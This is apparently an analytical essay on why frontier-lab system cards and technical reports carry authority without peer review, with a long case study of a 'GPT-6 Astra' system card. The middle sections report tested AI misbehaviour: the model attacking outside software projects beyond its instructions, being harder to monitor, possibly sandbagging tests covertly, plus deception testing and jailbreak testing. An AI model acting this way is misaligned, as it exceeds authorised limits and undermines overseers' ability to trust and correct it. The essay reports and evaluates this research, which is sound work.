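# Frontier lab technical reports and system cards as sources of authority without peer review

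## Technical reports, system cards and peer review

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. When a lab releases a model, it usually also publishes a document that reports test scores, the dangers the lab looked for and the precautions it took. The lab writes the document, chooses what to include and posts it on its own website or a public server without prior review by a journal or conference. Governments, journalists and academic researchers rely heavily on these documents because outsiders have few other ways to learn what the newest models can do.

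This report uses "lab reports" to mean technical reports, system cards and risk reports. A technical report is a lab's own account of a model's design, training and test results, written mainly for other researchers. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its capability tests, safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. In a risk report, a lab argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. A risk report can appear between launches and cover more than one model. Anthropic published a pilot risk report in October 2025 on the danger that its own models might sabotage its work. These categories can overlap. For example, OpenAI included the GPT-4 system card in the GPT-4 technical report.

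### Peer review and preprints

In peer review, independent specialists assess a paper to help a journal or conference decide whether to accept it. At a journal, an editor first decides whether a manuscript is worth sending out for review. Two or three specialists then read it and write reports, usually without revealing their names to the authors. The editor uses the reports to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes, and the same specialists may read the revised version. Several rounds of review can take a year.

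Most peer review in machine learning happens at conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit papers by a fixed date. Three or more reviewers, who usually do not see the authors' names, score each paper and comment on it, and the authors get a week or so to reply. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the scores against the replies and recommends a decision. There is normally one round of review, which takes three to four months and covers thousands of papers at once.

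Reviewers in either system rarely rerun the experiments. They ask for missing comparisons, object to conclusions that go beyond the data, and can block publication until the authors address their objections. How reliably they do this is disputed, but someone other than the author decides whether a paper appears, which is not true of lab reports.

A preprint is a paper made public before peer review or without it, often on the server arXiv. The server's moderators check that a submission is on topic and in proper form, but not whether it is correct. Many preprints later pass review and many never undergo it, and the two kinds look much the same. OpenAI posted its GPT-4 report on arXiv, laid out like any other research paper.

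### From model cards to system cards

The template for today's cards came from a refereed paper. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and their colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They worried that buyers learned of a model's faults only after using it. For instance, commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and their documentation did not warn of this.

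The proposed model card had nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues mainly proposed breaking test scores down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex. They wrote two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a model that flags toxic comments.

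"Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that proposed model cards, gave companies plenty of room to withhold information. A card's section on model details was not meant to force anyone to "reveal proprietary training techniques", and the paper acknowledged that describing the training data might be impossible in practice.

The term "system card" came from Meta in February 2022. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) wanted to document whole systems, including how their components interact and what personal data they use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained that the same image classifier may do quite different work in a tool that removes banned posts than in one that ranks a feed. Meta's first card explained how Instagram orders the posts in a user's feed, and the company hoped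 ordinary users would understand it.

OpenAI adopted the name "system card" within weeks but used it for a different purpose. Meta had been explaining a working product to its users, whereas OpenAI wanted to explain why a new product was safe enough to release. In April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group of trusted users. The accompanying document, whose file name was "system-card", summarised "initial findings on potential risks" and the steps OpenAI was taking against them, according to the opening lines reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A year and a half later, OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

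### The GPT-4 report

The decisive document was OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. The report described the model as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained to predict the next piece of text and then tuned with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", OpenAI withheld further details, including the model's size, hardware, computing power, the make-up of the training data and the training method.

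Because of this omission, readers cannot test one of the report's main scientific claims. OpenAI said it had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, before training finished. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to much smaller models, where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the loss that no amount of computing power removes. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. But the graph shows computing power only relative to GPT-4's, with no absolute figures, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code.

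The exam scores were easier to check, and OpenAI took some care over them. A minority of the exam questions had appeared in the training data, a problem known as contamination, which inflates scores. For each exam, the company also ran a version without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It disclosed that it had accidentally included parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, in the training data, and it excluded that benchmark from the results.

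*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a preprint from the same month as OpenAI's report, criticizes it for omitting almost everything needed to understand the architecture. A later survey, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credits the report with setting a precedent for openness by presenting benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and frank accounts of limitations together. Both judgements are fair. OpenAI disclosed more about how the model behaved but less about how it had made the model, which readers would need to know to explain that behaviour.

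Other companies moved the same way. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, compared several cards that drew on the Mitchell template. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one filtered web collection and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available data. The card for BLOOMZ, from the research collaboration BigScience, came with a detailed account of its data sources. NTIA objected that because each developer chooses what to include, readers cannot "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". If a card has little on training data, the company may be hiding something or may never have looked.

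### Late cards, missing cards and current practice

For years nothing obliged a lab to publish a card on time, or at all, though laws in some places now require documents of this kind. Two cases drew attention in spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most powerful model, in late March but published no technical report until mid-April, and critics found the report too thin to judge the model's risks. On 14 April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, although the company said the model beat some of its existing ones at programming. In a TechCrunch story carried by AllSides (2025), a spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That may well have been true, but it meant that the lab decided which of its models needed a safety document, and outsiders had no document from which to judge the decision.

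Practice still varies by company, as *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues) found in a September 2025 survey. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards with safety tests. OpenAI's included evaluations by outside groups, while Anthropic organised its tests around its own policy on scaling up models. Google preferred model cards, with separate safety guidance for developers, and Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. Meta had published 22 system cards, mostly explaining how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. A "system card" can therefore be a page on why a video appeared in someone's feed or a book-length document on whether a model could help to build a weapon. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, found no common structure and warned that buyers would struggle to compare products.

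### Inside the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is book-length. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing the model. Counting the appendices added since, it has 99 figures. It names no authors and uses "we" throughout, whereas the GPT-4 report at least ended by listing who had done what.

The card opens with a seven-point safety summary. A few short paragraphs on data and training mention diverse datasets, filtering to reduce personal information and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but omit the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The card then covers controls on the model's use inside OpenAI, tests of how it handles harmful requests, its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), health advice and factual errors. Two long parts cover alignment, meaning here whether the model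 stays within what people have authorised, and monitorability, meaning whether an overseer could detect it if the model did not.

The last part of the main text rates the model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. Astra reached Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity and High, the next level down, for biology and chemistry. It stayed below High for improving AI systems. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended release and the company's leadership made the decision, using an internal report on safeguards that is public only in summary.

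Much of the evidence comes from in-house tests. To estimate how often Astra would overstep, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, and had Astra redo the final turn of each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor then graded misconduct from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times; it flagged neither at level 4. The comparison is careful because both models faced identical tasks, but the tasks, simulator, monitor and scale are all OpenAI's own. OpenAI also based part of its judgement about self-improvement on its own test of 41 real bugs from its research.

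Outsiders can more easily check results on public benchmarks, which include four of the cybersecurity tests and the health tests. They would still need to match OpenAI's choices. OpenAI used an updated scoring rule for ExploitBench, and it built a new grader for SEC-Bench Pro after finding that the public one misjudged answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI doubts the figure. In one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from its training and used that to break in. On an internal version limited to flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge ended, its best success rate was 31.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who had only the public score would greatly overestimate the model's ability.

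The card relies on unpublished laboratory data to test for the most dangerous biological capabilities. In one test, the model had to predict how well three little-known bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying receptors from 35 mammals. Astra's standard version scored 0.42 and a version without refusal training scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that setting one was difficult. The conclusion that Astra falls short of Critical in biology rests on four tests of this sort, so it depends as much on the thresholds as on the scores, and the card gives readers little basis for arguing for different thresholds.

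OpenAI's security specialists also provide a kind of expert testimony. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it for safety without suggesting approaches. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI has not named either product because the flaws may still be unpatched.

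Outsiders supplied several passages of the card. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested alignment and monitorability. Apollo Research looked for deception, SecureBio for biological risk, Irregular for hacking ability and Gray Swan for weakness against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Four private firms, not named in the card, attacked the safeguards. Some of these groups' findings are awkward for OpenAI. In AISI's simulations of difficult hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Apollo had three days of testing and judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

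These contributors ran their own experiments on the model, which referees seldom do. But they did not referee the card itself. Each examined part of the model's behaviour, OpenAI presented the results in its own document, and the card describes no stage at which an outsider could send the whole argument back for revision.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that access was at first limited to businesses, so most people could not repeat any of the tests on the first day. A well-funded group with access could rerun the public benchmarks and try its own jailbreaks. It could not rerun most of the monitorability work, which depends on the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering), because OpenAI does not expose that to customers. It also could not obtain the versions without refusal training or safeguards that several of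 the tests used. Comparing successive cards would not solve this problem, since OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

OpenAI is also most candid in that unrepeatable part of the card. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that if the model tried to underperform on tests covertly, the company would probably not catch it reliably. A company gains little by inventing such findings, which is a reason to believe them, but their inclusion is a weaker reason to believe the reassuring findings nearby.

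OpenAI has kept revising the card since publication, and its log had six entries by the end of September. On September 9, OpenAI added limits to its alignment claims and removed a plot it thought confusing. On September 22, it corrected health scores that were wrong because of a misconfigured test, without giving the old figures in the log. A journal would normally issue a correction and leave the original in place. Many readers will have seen only OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page companion that reproduces the card's seven-point summary but omits the sentence, at the end of the point on alignment, that directs readers to the limitations of the tests.

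### Why the labs publish this way

Speed is the most obvious reason labs publish without peer review, though the evidence for this lies more in the publication dates than in anything the labs argue. A card is supposed to inform people on the day they can first use a model, but conference review takes months. OpenAI added an appendix on two further models nineteen days after the Astra card appeared. By the time a review was finished, the lab would often have replaced the model. Speed doesn't explain why review hardly ever follows publication, since a lab could post its report at once and submit it to a journal or conference afterwards.

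In 2023 OpenAI openly cited trade secrecy as a reason for withholding technical details, a reason that applies mostly to model size, data and training method. It also cited safety, and promised to share more detail with third parties who could advise on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness. It is hard for outsiders to separate the two motives, because both are reasons to withhold the same information.

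The strongest reason to withhold particular material is that publishing it could be dangerous. Meta noted in 2022 that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system. The Astra card offers firmer examples: unpatched software flaws, and biological attack scenarios that OpenAI keeps private because they could instruct an attacker. Labs also have reason to withhold test questions, because published ones may end up in the next model's training data and no longer be a useful test. OpenAI describes a set of 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, as uncontaminated because it is unpublished.

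Labs can still have outsiders review their work in confidence. OpenAI showed its biological scenarios to selected outsiders for comment, and SecureBio tested a version of Astra without its refusal training. But the labs choose who the reviewers are, which parts they see, and how long they have.

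## The argument that authority over AI risk passed to academia, and its rivals

An official who reads in a system card that a new model falls below some danger threshold can rarely test the claim, and so has to decide how much to trust the lab. A source has epistemic authority when people treat its word as a reason to believe something they have not checked. This differs from the power to give orders. A regulator may be able to delay a model it knows nothing about, while a lab has no such official power but may persuade the regulator that the model is harmless. Evidence that people believe a source doesn't show that they should, because people can grant epistemic authority to a source that doesn't deserve it.

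### Relying on experts

Taking someone's word can be rational. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes cases where person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a proposition, p. B may have no evidence about p, only evidence about A, and in particular about whether A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for. Hardwig, a philosopher, believed in relativity although he could not follow the mathematics. He thought it would be absurd to call such beliefs irrational, because people would then become less rational as their culture learned more.

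Hardwig required that a chain of people relying on one another end with someone who holds the evidence, a condition that matters a good deal for lab reports. If a newspaper relies on a government assessment and the assessment relies on a system card, the newspaper's readers have no better support for the claim than the card gave. Asking a second expert about the first makes the chain longer, and the person asking still relies on someone else. Hardwig's layman also needs experts mainly because he lacks training and talent. A professor of machine learning has the training to judge a system card but usually lacks the access to the model needed to check it, so the specialist a layman would normally consult is partly a layman too.

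Hardwig later called this sort of trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that too pessimistic. If you sat in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby described the passing traffic, you would have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you then opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold, you would lose that reason, even if you knew nothing about the cars.

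Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge between two experts who disagree: how well each argues and answers the other, whether other experts agree, how those who assess experts rate them (including by credentials), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policy makers ask almost the same questions.

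A frontier lab is an unusual source because it has the best access to the model and also the most to gain from a favourable account. Its track record helps a novice only if someone has checked its earlier claims. Often there is no second expert with comparable access to answer the lab's arguments, so the novice can't compare how well the two sides argue.

### Organised scepticism and second-hand witnesses

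Scientists are supposed to treat each other's claims differently. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) named four norms that he thought governed their conduct. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in a non-political sense, makes findings common property and rules out secrecy. Disinterestedness bars them from distorting results for private gain, and organised scepticism requires them to scrutinise claims critically before accepting them.

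Universalism seems to forbid judging a claim by who makes it, which is what Hardwig's layman does. The two are compatible only under a division of labour, in which the public can rely on the source because specialists somewhere have tested the claim without doing so. The case for trusting a lab report therefore depends heavily on whether anyone has tested its claims in this way.

Often nobody has independently checked the claims in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, starts from Merton's norms and reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. The sample is tiny, so the upper confidence limit for the share of papers citing such a check is 27.8%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. A paper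 also can't cite a replication done after it is published, so the count was bound to be low. The result does suggest that alignment researchers seldom arrange independent checks before they publish.

Another way to win belief is to make readers feel that they were present. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer studied Robert Boyle's experiments with an air pump around 1660, when hardly anyone else owned one. Boyle performed some trials before fellow members of the Royal Society. He also wrote long, detailed reports, with engravings of the apparatus and accounts of failed trials, so that distant readers could picture the scene. Shapin and Schaffer called this virtual witnessing. The GPT-6 Astra card is similarly long and candid, and it probably affects readers in much the same way. Vivid detail and admitted failures can make readers confident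 in a claim they still can't check. Thomas Hobbes raised a related objection at the time, which was that the Royal Society decided who could watch.

The sociologist Max Weber described how authority can outlive the people who first held it. Followers gather around someone with exceptional gifts, and if they want the arrangement to last, they attach the authority to offices that others can fill and procedures that others can follow. In the same way, a field that began with a few compelling writers might end up deferring to professors and referees, or equally to a company's safety committee and its written framework.

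### The transfer argument

The case that academia inherited the authority has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Authority on AI risk once lay with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.
2. It moved to credentialed machine learning researchers.
3. Those researchers' credentials rest on academic vetting.
4. Authority on AI risk therefore moved to academia.

The argument's starting point, that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the early authorities on AI risk, is roughly right for a small audience. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published mostly online. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that many of today's prominent safety researchers say his writings drew them into the field. Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into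 paperclips, and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) also traces the field's intellectual roots to these two men. But Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and Oxford University Press published his book, so academia had a share of the authority from the beginning. The two men also persuaded few people outside their own circle. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

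The best evidence that authority then moved to machine learning researchers is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors posted in June 2016. The paper sets aside superintelligence and describes how an ordinary cleaning robot might cause accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid doing so, or switch off its own camera so that it saw no mess to clean. It might need more human feedback than anyone has time to give, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous. For each of the five problems, the paper proposes experiments that a machine learning researcher could start at once. Navaie cites it among the texts that defined alignment research, alongside Bostrom's, as do Bo and colleagues.

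*Concrete Problems* also fits the transfer argument poorly. Three of its six authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI, then a non-profit. The other two were doctoral students at Stanford and Berkeley. The paper that did most to make AI risk respectable among machine learning researchers therefore came largely from companies, and it remained a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

The second piece of evidence is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no data or argument for a referee to examine, and it persuaded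 people because of who had signed it.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman warned novices against just counting experts, because a person who merely follows others adds no weight to their opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this warning does not hold in general. Even if Coady is right, the variety of the signatories is probably better evidence than their number. Hinton, for example, had just left Google and had less to gain from the company's success than a chief executive did.

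Academic vetting largely produced these researchers' credentials. Universities gave Hinton and Bengio their degrees and chairs, and referees accepted the papers that made them famous. But those referees were judging work on how neural networks learn, not the chance that such networks will one day kill everyone. A person who knows why networks behave as they do is worth hearing on whether they could escape control, but that knowledge isn't enough to settle the question. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear of extinction, so a novice who goes by credentials alone gets two opposite answers.

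Groups outside academia also vet people in this field. An author who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum, a site where many of these researchers publish, must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not regard a professional job in alignment as enough. A student whom Bo and colleagues interviewed suspected that people in AI safety are somewhat prejudiced against universities, believing that much of the good research has come from elsewhere.

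Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A doctor who trained at a university and now works for a drug company is qualified, but that doesn't mean the university vouches for the company's trials. For academia to hold authority over a claim, academics must judge the claim itself and other people must adjust their beliefs in response. This rarely happens with system cards. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly defines academic authority as the institutional capacity to make knowledge "credible and contestable", and expressly separates it from prestige. By that definition, universities gained no new authority over the companies' claims when researchers brought their academic prestige to the companies.

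Many academics did not want to take up the subject in any case. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that might take over and speed up AI research. Everyone they interviewed at a frontier company had thought seriously about this and discussed it at work. Academics were more sceptical and had often given it little thought, and one participant said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample was not random (the team invited 182 people), but academia can hardly have taken charge of this risk when its own researchers find it embarrassing to discuss.

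Academic attitudes to AI safety may be changing. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students. A group of researchers is also founding a peer-reviewed journal for alignment. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they promise to pay reviewers and to rapidly review foundational work that existing venues underserve. In a companion post, *An alignment journal features and policies*, they acknowledge that online publication is very fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but complain that most get no expert review. If the journal succeeds, academia will have more of the review procedure that the transfer argument presupposes.

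### The labs as heirs

If authority goes to whoever can best observe the models, it should have gone to the labs. Transformer reports that companies and well-funded non-profits now do much of the safety work that universities might once have done. Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models, although some employees apparently have little more access than academics. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that everyone thinks "the AI labs have the best scientists" and therefore know what they are talking about, which the manager called very problematic. This is one person's impression of what others believe, but it is a precise description of epistemic authority.

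Lab researchers have a respectable argument for their own standing. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had watched several years of progress at first hand and had seen each period's objections prove false. In Goldman's terms, this is a claim to both a good view and a good track record. Sceptics in the same study answered that labs depend on investors rather than reviewers, and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

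That reply is part of a broader argument about industry's influence on evidence. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe how a company can shape the scientific record without faking anything. It can publish favourable internal studies and withhold unwelcome ones, or choose study designs unlikely to reveal harm. It can also fund outside academics whose honest work happens to suit it, and restrict the data other researchers would need.

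Their clearest example of biased design concerns statistical thresholds. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results at the lenient level of p < 0.1, where p is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Later studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, corrected strictly for the number of comparisons. One of them found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The raw p of 0.015 rose to 0.076 after correction, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the threshold Meta had used for benefits. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the bias lies in applying a stricter standard to harms than to benefits.

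Most of the cases that Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss come from social media, tobacco and oil, and the analogy with AI labs is imperfect. Tobacco companies never gained by telling people that cigarettes were dangerous, but an AI lab can gain from a warning, since a system powerful enough to threaten the world sounds like one worth paying for. Transformer accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", meaning that they predict catastrophe and then present themselves as the people to prevent it. A lab therefore has reason to overstate both how capable its model is and how well its safeguards contain the danger.

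Transformer quotes an unnamed former OpenAI employee describing an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers before release. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and the prospect of refusal put people off starting certain projects. A former researcher there also said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. This is thin evidence about a single company, and Transformer's main funder is also a major funder of AI safety work, so the magazine is not neutral. Still, readers of a published paper have no means of seeing the kind of filtering described in these accounts.

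Peer-reviewed venues may be subject to the same influence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a 2024 issue of the journal *First Monday* on the ideologies behind AI, argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If they are right, submitting lab reports to a computer science conference for peer review would help less than one might hope.

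### How far a reassuring report should move a reader

A lab's interest in the outcome doesn't make its report worthless, and simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much it is worth. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk from a new model is low. If the risk really is low, the lab will report "low risk" with probability 0.95. If the risk is not low, the lab will still report "low risk" with probability 0.6, because its tests missed something or because it read doubtful results kindly. The lab reports "low risk", and by Bayes' rule the reader's new level of belief is

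(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 0.86.

The report raises the reader's belief only from 0.80 to 0.86. Now suppose an independent check makes false reassurance much harder and cuts the 0.6 to 0.1. The same report then raises belief to 0.76 / 0.78, or about 0.97. The difference comes from the ratio between the two reporting probabilities, which is about 1.6 without the check and 9.5 with it. A stricter check might also block some true reports, but this has surprisingly little effect. If the 0.95 fell to 0.7, a report that passed would still raise belief to about 0.97.

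A second lab cannot easily replace the check. If another lab with the same error rates tested the model independently and also reported "low risk", belief would rise from 0.86 to about 0.91, but it would stay at 0.86 if that lab had relied only on the first.

The result is very different when the lab does not report "low risk". In the version without a check, the reader's belief that the risk is low should then fall from 0.80 to about 0.33. The lab nearly always reports low risk, so its failure to do so is informative.

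Hardwig would object to treating the report as evidence at all, since he held that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for p. The calculation holds either way, because it only measures how confident B may reasonably be. The harder problem is that nobody outside a lab knows the true value of the figure assumed to be 0.6. A reader who puts it at 0.2 and a reader who puts it at 0.9 can study the same system card with equal care and reach quite different beliefs, and nothing in the card will show which reader is right.

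### Famous names and a scattered community

Authority over AI risk may have stayed with individuals, with only the kind of individual changing. The 2023 statement fits this reading better than the view that authority passed to academia or the labs. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, reporters sought his views and did not start asking the University of Toronto or Google for theirs. A professor's title shows that other academics once judged the professor's work, but they have not reviewed what the professor says in a newspaper interview. In Weber's terms, such authority is still personal, with academic rank as one of its sources.

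Well-known scientists probably carry the most weight on how worried to be about AI in general, and labs on what a particular model can do. People may reasonably ask Hinton whether advanced AI could escape human control, but only those who have tested Astra know whether it can predict how a bat coronavirus enters a cell.

A last possibility is that no institution ever held the authority. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community", a set of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups shared an interest in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and in longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly. The paper examines how the community sustains itself through web forums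 and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It describes an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models at a tech company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The community has members in companies, universities and policy organisations, so it keeps a say in how people discuss AI.

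*Concrete Problems* bears this out, since its authors went on to work in labs, a university and government. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the non-profit where the outside evaluator METR began, and by 2025 was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Authority can be spread across many institutions and still belong to a small group of people. Transformer reports that a few donors fund much of the field's non-profit work, and that researchers, evaluators and lab staff in the San Francisco area are often friends, housemates or couples. A government that consults a lab, an evaluator and a professor may believe their opinions are independent when they are closer to a single opinion.

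Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe only this community and largely left out rival groups, chiefly researchers in AI ethics, so their study can't show how far the community's authority extends. Other evidence suggests that its authority has limits and that different audiences may defer to different people. Participants with ties to Chinese research told Field and colleagues that people there widely doubt the idea of an intelligence explosion, and some Europeans reported similar doubts. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and found that the technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least.

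### Evidence that could separate these readings

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers. Publication counts like this can show who writes about AI risk but not whom readers believe. If academia holds the authority, we should see governments give refereed findings more weight than unrefereed ones, and a rejection by referees should damage a claim. Labs should also have a reason to submit their reports for review, as drug companies do with major trials.

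If the labs hold authority over AI risk, officials and reporters should repeat lab claims that no outsider could check, even after outsiders have failed to reproduce earlier ones. If authority belongs to individual scientists, it should follow them when they change employers, and a claim should be less persuasive without the famous name attached. If authority was never concentrated, a source that convinces the British government might not convince machine learning professors or Chinese companies.

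Citations are uncertain evidence of authority, because an official may cite a system card only because no other document describes the model, while privately doubting half of it. Disagreements show more clearly whom readers trust, since readers have to choose whom to believe when a lab reports that a safeguard works and an outside evaluator reports that it doesn't.

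## Who publishes and who is cited

Universities and companies had fairly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood's summary of a *Science* paper for MIT's business school. Companies then came to dominate because they had more computing power and data, which also made hiring easier.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared a decade of AI publications and found that universities still produced the vast majority. Papers with a company author drew significantly more citations and considerably more attention online. Earlier, Hartmann and Henkel had found no clear citation advantage for companies in 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016, while Klinger and colleagues had found one in about 90,000 preprints, even after allowing for each paper's year, subject and number of institutions. Färber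 and Tampakis suggest that citation habits may have changed in more recent years.

Companies have this advantage partly because other researchers need what they make. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. They recorded only the citations each paper most depended on: the pretrained models it used, its datasets and the best earlier scores it tried to beat. Eighty-seven of the papers used a pretrained model, and companies had made nearly all of those models. Most of the cited works from 2022 came from industry, although companies wrote only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive.

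Aitken and colleagues describe this as at least three times the expected rate, but the gap depends on the comparison. Forty-four of the 100 sampled papers had at least one company author, so at this conference companies were not much more prominent in the work they cited than in the sampled papers.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. The method probably misses much in-house research, since a company's own staff may not acknowledge their employer as a funder. Gnewuch and colleagues wonder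 whether the slight fall means that companies were moving to their own publishing channels. Their data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't cover the commercial race that followed.

### Five companies and six universities

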